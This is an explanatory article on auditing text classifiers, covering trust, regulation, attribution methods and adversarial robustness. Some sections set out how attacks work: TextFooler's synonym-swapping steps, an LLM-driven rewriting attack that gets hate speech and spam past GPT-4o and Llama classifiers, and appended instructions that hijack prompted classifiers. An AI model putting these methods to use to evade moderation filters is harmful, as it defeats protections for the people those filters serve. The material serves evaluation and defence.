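# Explainability and Adversarial Robustness of Text Classifiers: Auditing Whether a Classifier Can Be Trusted

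## What a text classifier is and what would justify trusting it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes and usually gives a probability for each class. Sentiment classifiers sort film or product reviews into positive and negative. Topic classifiers file news stories under headings such as sport or business, and toxicity classifiers flag abusive comments for a website's moderators. Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts in a test set that it labels correctly.

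A classifier can score well on such a test and still base its answers on words that have nothing to do with the label. It can also change a correct answer when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Researchers in explainability try to find out what a classifier bases its answers on. Researchers in adversarial robustness measure how well a classifier keeps its correct answers under changes that preserve the meaning, including changes intended to make it fail.

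### From words to probabilities

The simplest design gives every word a weight. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text, and the sum, or score, decides the class. A toy version for film reviews needs only five weighted words:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| wonderful | +1.0 |
| superb | +0.2 |
| slow | −0.8 |
| dull | −1.0 |
| Spielberg | +1.5 |

All other words have weight 0. The answer is "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The probability of "positive" is the sigmoid of the score s, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 for a score of zero. In the text "a wonderful Spielberg film", "wonderful" adds 1.0, "Spielberg" adds 1.5 and the other words add nothing. The score is therefore 2.5, and the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + 0.082), or 0.92.

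A classifier with more than two classes has a set of weights for each class, which it uses to compute a score for that class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In real systems the weights come from training. Logistic regression, the standard method for models of this kind, can start with every weight at zero and work through texts that people have labelled. After each text, the training program adds a small multiple of (y − p) to the weight of every word in it, where p is the predicted probability that the text is positive and y is the true label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The rule doesn't distinguish words that are reasons for the label from words that merely accompany it, so a favourable review raises the weight of the director's name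 as much as that of "wonderful". Words that appear equally often in good and bad reviews receive both increases and decreases, and their weights tend to stay near zero.

Word-weight models also ignore word order, so the toy classifier gives both "wonderful, not dull" and "dull, not wonderful" a score of 0. BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, does better because it represents each word in context. It converts every word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers, and its successive layers revise each vector using the others, so that "dull" after "not" ends up with a different vector from "dull" alone. BERT gained its general command of language by predicting masked words in a large body of text. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer that computes one score per class and continues the training on labelled examples, which is known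 as fine-tuning. The smaller of the two original versions has about 110 million adjustable numbers, but none of them is the weight of "Spielberg". The name's contribution depends on every other word in the review, so nobody can read it off the model as they can from the table above.

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and prompt a large language model with a description of the classes and a request to reply with one of them. Such a model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. If "positive" gets 0.60, "negative" gets 0.20 and other continuations share the rest, rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives the positive class a probability of 0.75. Some commercial services return only the text of the reply, so the user gets a label but no probability.

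### Shortcuts, and why held-out accuracy misses them

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Researchers also call it a spurious correlation once a model relies on it. In the toy classifier, the shortcut is "Spielberg". A director's name expresses no opinion about a film, but here it has more weight than any word of praise. This would happen if most of the training reviews that mentioned Spielberg were favourable. As a result, "a dull Spielberg film" scores −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5 and is classified as positive with probability 0.62.

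Developers guard against overfitting, where a model does well only on the examples it trained on, by testing it on labelled texts held back from training. This does not guard against shortcuts if the held-out texts come from the same source as the training texts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews mention Spielberg, 95 of those 100 are favourable, and the developer sets aside 200 reviews at random for the test. The test set will contain about 20 Spielberg reviews, about 19 of them favourable. A classifier that outputs "positive" whenever the name appears will get about 19 of the 20 right. A classifier that responds to the reviewers' actual opinions also makes some mistakes, and may do no better on these reviews. Because the split is random, the name on average predicts the label as well in the test set as it did in training.

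Reviews from another source, where Spielberg's films were less well received, would show the difference between the two classifiers. If only half of the Spielberg reviews there were favourable, the shortcut would be right half the time. The shortcut's single error in the original test set is a clue, but it is mixed in with the classifier's other errors, and a developer would have to suspect the name already to sort the errors by it.

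Real classifiers have the same problem. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on classifiers that look for signs of mental illness in social media posts. These did well on held-out posts but may have relied on post tags, job positions and special occasions that were frequent in the training data. The paper also examines a BERT-based classifier of Amazon reviews, which correctly labelled one review negative with high confidence. LIME, an attribution method (one that scores each word's contribution to a prediction), ranked "back", "the", "anything" and "through" among the most important words. When the researchers removed some of these, the label changed to "positive", although "too slow" and "give up" were still in the text. When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable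 review, the label changed to "negative". Two reviews picked for illustration cannot show how common the fault is, but the edits are better evidence than the ranking because they show that the output depended on those words, whether or not LIME scored them properly.

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether its prediction rests on relevant words. In the toy case, "a wonderful film" gets a probability of 0.73, and adding the shortcut word "Spielberg" raises it to 0.92. Tung and colleagues collected human judgements on roughly 8,000 predictions to evaluate TOKI, their automatic check on whether a prediction rests on relevant words. They found that confidence could not be used to distinguish the well-grounded predictions from the others.

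### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether people trust a classifier is a different matter from whether they should. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, a paper by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists at Saarland University, treat trust as an attitude that a person has towards a system and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Their definition has two conditions. A system is trustworthy to a given person in a given context if and only if

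- (a) it works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing (a), if they came to believe it.

People's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. A judge may put great trust in a racist program that assesses defendants, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system while knowing that it is reliable. Kästner and colleagues recommend that engineers aim for trustworthiness first, because designers have more control over it than over people's attitudes and because a bad system that people trust can do great harm.

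The second condition is phrased as a conditional because a system can be trustworthy to someone who has never formed a view about it. Tung and colleagues adopt the definition but require that the person *has* a justified belief, which excludes that case. They then narrow it to single predictions, and count a prediction as trustworthy when it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague. They note that meeting the written specification may not be enough, since a hiring system has to be fair even if fairness isn't in the requirements.

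Justification also varies from person to person. Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, which requires that a person have access to the reasons for their belief. On this view, a new cancer-detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into how it works. Similarly, a toxicity classifier might be trustworthy to its developer but not to the moderators who act on its flags.

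Much of the literature assumes that explanations make people trust a system more. Kästner and colleagues call this the explainability-trust hypothesis and find the evidence for it mixed. Some experiments found that explanations increased trust, others found no effect, and a few found that they reduced it. They suggest that an explanation may not increase trust if the person already trusts the system completely, doesn't understand the explanation, or learns from it that something is wrong. *Who to Trust, How and Why*, a 2023 review of work on AI ethics principles and trust, also found the empirical results unclear, and the papers it covered rarely addressed whether the explanations were accurate.

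An audit can rightly reduce trust in a classifier. Anyone who learns how much the toy classifier depends on "Spielberg" should trust it less. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, argues that research has focused on using explanations to identify correct predictions, at the expense of using them to show when to withhold trust.

Kästner and colleagues' claim for explanations concerns condition (b). They claim that accurate explanations help a person understand a system, and that this understanding helps justify a belief that the system works. They present this as a point of epistemology that no survey of users could settle. The claim depends heavily on the explanations being accurate, and they leave to later research which explanations justify such a belief, and under what conditions.

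### What the official frameworks ask for

Most official accounts of trustworthy AI include both explainability and robustness. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, appointed by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines' seven requirements include "technical robustness and safety", which covers resilience to attack, and "transparency", which covers explainability. The group linked the first to a principle of preventing harm and the second to a principle of "explicability". It said that all seven requirements support each other, but did not explain how robustness and transparency do so.

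The EU's AI Act made both into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", what the system can provide to help explain its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act uses "robustness" mostly to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake, under cybersecurity, so what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness falls largely under that heading.

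Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review noted that the Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. Annex III covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other fields, so a classifier that sorts job applications could fall under it, while one that sorts film reviews would not. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

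The Act connects the two articles at one point, by requiring the instructions under Article 13 to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. This is a duty to disclose, and it does not make explanations a means of checking robustness or the reverse. Recital 66, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside Article 15, justifies all the high-risk requirements together, from data quality to human oversight, as necessary to reduce risks to health and safety, without giving a specific reason for pairing these two.

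The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, and the framework is now under revision. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It covers robustness, meaning sustained performance "under a variety of circumstances", in "valid and reliable", and adversarial examples in "secure and resilient", much the same split as in the AI Act. "Explainable and interpretable" is a separate characteristic, under which developers should describe how a system functions in terms suited to the user's role and skill.

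NIST comes closest to giving a reason. It warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not ensure trustworthiness, because they involve trade-offs and a system is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. That would justify pairing any two items on the list. More relevantly, NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque one is. On this view, transparency is partly a way to find out about a system's other properties. NIST does not develop the idea for explanations and robustness in particular.

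### The argument for examining both

The frameworks leave room for a more direct argument, which starts from the definition of trustworthiness:

1. Accuracy on held-out texts does not show how a classifier behaves on changed inputs.
2. Accuracy does not show the grounds of the classifier's answers.
3. A justified belief that the classifier works properly needs both.
4. Accuracy alone therefore cannot justify that belief, and anyone who wants to justify it has to examine the classifier's robustness and its grounds as well.

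The first premise is hard to dispute, because a test set contains texts as they were originally written and seldom includes two versions of a review that differ by one synonym. The toy classifier gives "wonderful" five times the weight of "superb", though most readers would consider them about equally positive. A word-substitution attack could exploit this difference, and the accuracy figure would not reflect the weakness. How much this matters depends on the context in condition (a). People who want to post abuse have a motive to reword it until it passes a toxicity filter, but nobody is likely to reword old newspaper articles to confuse an archive's topic classifier.

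The Spielberg example supports the second premise, that accuracy does not show a classifier's grounds, since two classifiers can have the same accuracy on different grounds. It does not follow that an explanation would show them. An explanation that highlighted "wonderful" when most of the score came from "Spielberg" would make matters worse by giving the user a false reason to believe that the classifier works.

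Premise 3 is the most open to objection. People often have good reason to rely on things they do not understand. The elderly driver knows that the navigation system is reliable, presumably without knowing how it finds a route. A long and varied record of correct answers might likewise give people good reason to rely on a classifier. Kästner and colleagues claim only that understanding a system "will often be helpful" for justification, which is much weaker than claiming that justification requires it.

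The best reply is that a track record supports a belief only about conditions like those in which it was established. Vocabulary shifts, new subjects come into the news, and spammers adapt to the filter. To expect the classifier to keep working under new conditions, we need some reason to think that whatever produced its correct answers so far will still produce them. Knowing the grounds for those answers would give us one, but tests on texts from many different sources might give us another without any explanations. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for classifiers in changing or hostile settings but doubtful in stable ones.

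Even if all three premises hold, they call for two examinations, which separate teams could carry out independently. Treating the subjects jointly makes sense only if the properties, or the tests for them, bear on each other. Cresswell (2025) defends a general form of this claim in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. He considers five aspects of trustworthy AI, including robustness and explainability, and argues that work on one often damages another. For instance, adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs as well as the originals, can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. Cresswell deliberately covers only harmful interactions, so his survey gives a reason to study robustness and explainability together but doesn't show whether they help or hinder each other on balance.

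Tung and colleagues argue that explainability and robustness are overlapping but separate problems, because swapping in a synonym can change a prediction that has good grounds, and a prediction that withstands such changes can still rest on a shortcut. If they are right, robustness testing won't find every shortcut, and explanations may reveal some that it misses.

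## Adversarial robustness of a text classifier

A classifier is robust only relative to some list of permitted changes. Let x be a text, y its correct label, f the classifier, and S(x) the set of permitted rewrites of x, including x itself. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

The condition fails if the classifier gives even one rewrite a different label. That rewrite is an adversarial example if a reader would still label it y.

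The verdict depends on what S(x) contains. The toy classifier gives "a wonderful if slow film" a score of 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2 and the answer "positive". Different kinds of change have different effects on it:

| Permitted change | Rewrite | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a wonderful if slow film | +0.2 | positive |
| Typo | a wonderfull if slow film | −0.8 | negative |
| Synonym | a superb if slow film | −0.6 | negative |
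| Paraphrase that reorders the words | a slow film, if a wonderful one | +0.2 | positive |
| Inserted neutral word | a wonderful if slow Danish film | +0.2 | positive |

The misspelt word is not in the classifier's list, so it has weight 0. Reordering has no effect because the classifier ignores word order, and most neutral words also have weight 0. But "Spielberg" has a positive weight, and adding it to "a dull film" makes the answer positive, so the classifier is not robust to neutral insertions at that text. A developer who tested only reordered sentences would find no fault.

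In real systems, too, robustness depends on how the text is changed. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a large language model that marks students' answers. Paraphrasing the answers made almost no difference to the marks, typos made the marks less accurate, and synonym substitution reduced accuracy the most. But some substitutions changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, so part of that drop was not due to a weakness in the model.

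The word "every" makes the definition demanding. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found adversarial examples for 89.9% of the IMDB film reviews on which it tested BERT. Yet when it replaced words at random, about nine in ten reviews kept their label with a probability above 0.9. Harmful rewrites were therefore a small share of the possible ones for most reviews, so they are a danger mainly when someone is searching for them.

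### Why text differs from images

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers. An attacker can shift every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see, and the correct label clearly stays the same. S(x) can therefore be the set of all pictures within a small numerical distance of x.

No such distance works for text, because there is no word partway between "wonderful" and "superb", a reader can see every edit, and one short word such as "not" can reverse a sentence. A program can calculate which small shift in a word's vector would most damage the prediction, but it is hard to turn the shifted vector back into a valid word, as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

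*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses linguistic conditions to define which rewrites an attacker may make. Depending on the attacker's purpose, a rewrite may have to keep the meaning, stay grammatical, change few characters, or look unaltered to a reader. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar, whereas people who download an illegally shared document may know that someone has altered it and not care. A rewrite that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct label too, but if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

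### Word-substitution tests

TextFooler and PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency"), both published in 2019, are programs that search for synonym substitutions that make a classifier mislabel a text. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a 20-word text with five substitutes for each word has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Both programs therefore search greedily, settling one word at a time without going back.

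Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe TextFooler's procedure, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. Rank the words by this influence, leaving out function words such as "the".
2. For the most influential word, look up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together.
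3. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech, or that moves a vector for the whole sentence too far from the original.
4. If a remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, keep the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the one that most reduces the probability of the correct class, and go on to the next word.

The toy classifier gives "a wonderful if slow film" a 0.55 probability of being "positive". Deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.31, deleting "slow" raises it to 0.73, and deleting any other word leaves it unchanged, so the search tries replacing "wonderful" first. One synonym, "superb", is also an adjective, fits the sentence and roughly keeps its meaning. Substituting it lowers the score to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the probability to 0.35. This changes the classifier's answer to "negative", so the search ends after replacing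 one word.

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It ranks words by multiplying each word's influence by the fall in probability that its best substitute achieves, so an influential word with no damaging synonym ranks lower. It also replaces names with others of the same type that are frequent in texts from the other classes. In the toy case, that could mean swapping "Spielberg" for a director whose films get bad reviews. PWWS has no equivalent of TextFooler's third step. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) notes that it applies no check beyond WordNet's listing of the words as synonyms.

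TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on brief film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, and its accuracy on news topics from 94.2% to 12.5% by changing 22.0%. With PWWS, Ren and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an older type of neural network on IMDB reviews from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing fewer than 4% of the words.

Most of TextFooler's effect came from its choice of which words to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short reviews correctly. The ranking in step 1 is a rudimentary attribution, so the attack first finds the words the classifier relies on.

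### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Researchers summarise such tests with two measures. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts that the attack turns into errors. If A is the accuracy before the attack and R the attack success rate, then

accuracy under attack = A × (1 − R).

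The two can rank classifiers in opposite orders when the classifiers start from different accuracies. Suppose an attack on 1,000 texts gives these results:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 800 |
| Turned into errors | 380 | 280 |
| Still correct | 570 | 520 |
| Accuracy under attack | 57% | 52% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 35% |

Model P gives more correct answers under attack, so someone choosing a filter would probably prefer it, although attacks overturn a larger share of the answers it originally got right. Attack success rate alone can be badly misleading, because a program that labels every text "positive" has a rate of zero. For BERT on the short film reviews, the rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%.

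Neither measure is the same as robustness in the formal sense. A greedy search may make the classifier look more robust than it is by missing an adversarial example, or less robust by counting rewrites that a reader would label differently from the original.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The second kind of error was large. Jin and colleagues had asked people to label 100 film reviews altered by TextFooler, and their labels matched those of the originals 92% of the time. People also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, from 0 ("dissimilar") to 1 ("similar"), and the average was 0.91. Morris and colleagues objected that people will call two passages similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's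 texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that meant "agree". In one of them, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, which is hard to call an error given the new wording.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with a grammar checker and much stricter similarity thresholds, which they had set by asking people. The attack success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Some of the attacks that still succeeded exposed real faults in the classifier. For example, one review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and replacing "film" with "films" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

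Substitutions often go wrong because a word has several senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large fraction of the words produced by four widely used substitution methods were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and that methods based on WordNet ignored which sense of a word the sentence used. Jin and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money to another.

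Hauser and colleagues reached the harshest conclusion, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning. They had people rate single substitutions on a seven-point scale, and counted a text as valid only if every substitution in it scored above "somewhat agree". Even for TextFooler, the best of the four attacks they examined, only 24% of substitutions passed when people saw them in context. If the substitutions in a text are independent, a text with three of them is valid with probability 0.24³, or about 1.4%. After weighting such probabilities by how many words the attacks actually changed, they estimated that about 4% of texts were valid for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements.

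This standard is stricter than the definition of an adversarial example requires. Calling a plot "engineered" instead of "contrived" alters the sense a little, but the review is still unfavourable. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people still give altered reviews the correct label. They asked 378 people to classify original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks, all of which had fooled a smaller version of BERT. People correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For TextFooler, they correctly labelled 85.9%, not significantly below the originals, compared with 74.8% for PWWS and 55.4% for BAE, which is little better than chance.

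The objection is right about some attacks and overstated for others. Most of TextFooler's altered reviews keep their label, but many read badly, and people in the same survey recognised 60.3% of all the altered texts as the work of a computer. Clumsy wording would hurt a phishing email more than an abusive comment, which only has to remain abusive. The 2019 attack success rates exaggerated BERT's weakness, and how much they did so depends on how natural the altered text has to be.

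### Adversarial training

One defence is to train the classifier on the rewrites that harm it most. The aim is to find the settings θ of the model's adjustable numbers that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The inner "max" searches for the rewrite of each training text with the highest loss, and the outer "min" adjusts the model to reduce that loss. In the toy case, this rewrite might be "a superb if slow film", still labelled "positive". Training then raises the weight of "superb". Over many favourable reviews, the gap between the weights of "superb" and "wonderful" should narrow, so the substitution loses its effect.

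Since nobody can check every rewrite, developers approximate the inner step. They can run a program such as TextFooler on the training set and add the texts that fool the model. The alternative is to leave the words alone and disturb their vectors. If v stands for the vectors of the words in x, the inner step becomes

max over shifts δ no larger than ε of L(f_θ(v + δ), y).

Vectors change continuously, so the program can calculate a harmful direction without trying synonyms one by one. However, v + δ usually corresponds to no real text, so some methods keep the shifted vector inside the region that a word and its synonyms span. FLAT, introduced by Chen and Ji (2022) in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, instead adds a term to the objective that pushes a word and its substitute towards equal importance.

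Early results for training on altered texts were modest. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, and Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness. Hauser and colleagues got better results with less computation. They replaced influential words with random near-synonyms in every batch of training texts, which produced far more variety than a full attack could in the same time. This cut the success rate of the TextFooler attack from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp reviews, and from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. These results do not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, warn that models trained this way often fail against attacks stronger than those used in training.

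### Certified robustness by voting

Certification proves that no harmful rewrite exists, rather than searching for one. Zeng and colleagues' method, RanMASK, makes many copies of a text and hides random words in each. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the final answer. The proof works because a changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible.

If a text has ten words and each copy shows only two of them, there are 45 possible pairs, and each word appears in 9 of them, or 20%. Suppose 75% of the copies of the original text are labeled "positive". If an attacker changes one word, at most 20% of the copies can switch, so at least 55% will still be "positive" and the answer won't change. If the attacker changes two words, 17 of the 45 pairs contain at least one changed word, so 38% of the copies could switch. The "positive" share could then fall to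 37%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In general, for a text of h words with k visible and d changed, the share of copies that contain a changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by noticing that an attacker can only take away votes that the correct label had to begin with. If β is the share of "positive" votes among the original copies in which the targeted positions are visible, the loss is at most βΔ. With β = 0.6, the two-word attack above can remove only 23 percentage points, which leaves 52% and restores the guarantee. Since long texts have too many possible copies to check, the program samples them and uses a cautious statistical estimate of the vote, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

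The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works with any model. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) reuses the same votes to compute attributions with their own guarantee.

RanMASK certified more than half of AG News items against any change to five words, and more than half of SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, against any change to two. This guarantee may be stronger than is desirable, because it covers replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", after which the old label may be wrong. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this by voting over copies with random synonym substitutions, but its guarantee covers only the synonyms that the defender has listed in advance, not others that an attacker might use. *CluCERT* (2025) applies certification against word substitutions to large language models, also on SST-2 and AG News.

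Masking also lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that on AG News, RanMASK was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words hidden, and the typical guarantee covered one changed word. To cover five, RanMASK had to hide 90% of the words, and accuracy fell to 91.1%. The classifier then receives about four words of a 43-word news item. Five changed words would affect 40% of the copies, so without the refinement for β the original vote would have to exceed 90%. Four words are often enough to recognise a news topic, but they may not be enough to judge a review, where the opinion can depend on a single word.

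### How robust current language models are

Large language models that classify from a prompt now withstand simple word changes far better than BERT did, but rewrites tailored to the text still defeat them often. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. They began with PromptAttack, which uses a language model to introduce typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without regard to why the classifier gave its answer. They even removed the filters that normally reject heavily altered texts. They then ran their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor. The attack success rates were:

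| Texts | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 0% | 47.4% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% |
| False news claims | 1.2% | 65.5% | 0% | 100% |

Dynamic Deceptor prompts a language model to explain why the classifier gave a text its label, turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, and has the model follow them. It then checks the new label and a similarity score, and repeats this up to eight times. With GPT-4o, this cost about seven cents per text. Unlike TextFooler, it needs only the label, so hiding the classifier's probabilities does not protect against it.

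Validity is again in question here because a language model supplies the similarity score. In a simpler version of their attack, Sultana and colleagues found that many spam messages rewritten with Llama-3-70B were short fragments of the originals, yet the model had rated these fragments as highly similar to the originals. A message rewritten until GPT-4o no longer classifies it as hateful may not seem hateful to people either. The high success rates are best treated as upper limits until people have labelled the rewrites.

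Accidental errors are a separate problem, and models vary greatly in how they handle them. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models that sort users' requests by purpose. Among the 28 with competitive accuracy, converting text to lower case did no measurable harm, while random word swaps lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average. Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost 11.7. The experiment used only one random set of typos, so the exact ranking could change, but the differences are large enough to show that accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how well a model handles typos. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that word-level changes reduced the performance of Claude Opus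 4.5, a larger commercial model, about as much as that of open-weight models, though it used general benchmarks rather than text classification.

Prompted classifiers also have a weakness that BERT lacked, because they may treat part of the text as an instruction. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) measured the effect on sentiment classification by appending an adversarial instruction to each text. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 85.0%, and the newer GPT-5's fell from 93.0% to 47.5%.

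## How a prediction is explained

Researchers use several kinds of explanation to find out why a classifier chose a label. Attributions score each word individually, while rationales are passages meant to be sufficient grounds for the label. A user can also ask a large language model to explain its label in a sentence or two.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. Each method compares the text with a version in which some words are absent, and a developer has to decide what "absent" means. Deleting a word, masking it, or replacing it with a likely alternative can give different scores.

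### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method is word omission, which TextFooler also uses to choose the words it attacks. If f(x) is the classifier's output for text x, the score of word i is

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i).

The toy classifier gives "a wonderful Spielberg film" a score of 2.5. Removing "Spielberg" lowers the score to 1.0, so the name contributes 1.5. Removing only "wonderful" lowers it to 1.5, so that word contributes 1.0. "A" and "film" contribute nothing. These contributions match the table of weights because the classifier only adds up weights.

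The figures change if the developer explains the probability instead of the score. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.924 to 0.731, a contribution of 0.193, and deleting "wonderful" instead gives a contribution of 0.107. These add up to 0.300, but the two words together raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.924, or by 0.424. The sum falls short because the sigmoid flattens out at high scores, so deleting one word lowers the probability less when the other is still present.

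Omission takes one query per word plus one for the full text. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on a commercial service that returns probabilities.

### Gradients

Gradient methods work on the word vectors inside the model. If vᵢ is the vector of word i, the gradient ∂f/∂vᵢ lists how fast the output would change with each number in that vector. The gradient norm is the length of this list:

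φᵢ = ‖∂f/∂vᵢ‖.

A high norm means that a small shift in the word's vector would move the output a lot. Because a length is never negative, the norm does not show which class the word favours. Multiplying the gradient by the vector itself restores the sign:

φᵢ = vᵢ · ∂f/∂vᵢ.

This is gradient times input. It estimates how much the output would fall if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the output kept changing at its current rate. In the toy classifier, each word is a single number, 1 if present and 0 if absent. The gradient of the score is the word's weight, so the method gives 1.5 and 1.0 again. For the probability it gives only 0.105 and 0.070, because the sigmoid is already fairly flat at a score of 2.5. Researchers call this saturation. Sarpong and Commey give a more extreme case, the function 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the function's value by 0.993, but the gradient at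 x = 1 is only 0.034.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by following the output all the way from a baseline b, a set of vectors that stands for an empty text, to the actual vectors v:

φᵢ = (vᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(v − b))/∂vᵢ dα.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores then sum to f(v) − f(b), apart from a small numerical error. This property is called completeness. In the toy case, "Spielberg" gets 0.254 and "wonderful" gets 0.170, which sum to the full 0.424.

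All three methods need access to the model's internals. The first two take little compute because one forward and one backward pass through the network scores every word, while integrated gradients repeats both passes at each point. The points between b and v correspond to no real text, so integrated gradients depends partly on how the model behaves on inputs it would never receive in use.

### LIME and Shapley values

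LIME approximates the classifier near one text with a simple word-weight model:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random set of words from each.
2. Query the classifier for its output on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π that is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains word i and 0 if not, by minimising the sum of π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² over the copies.

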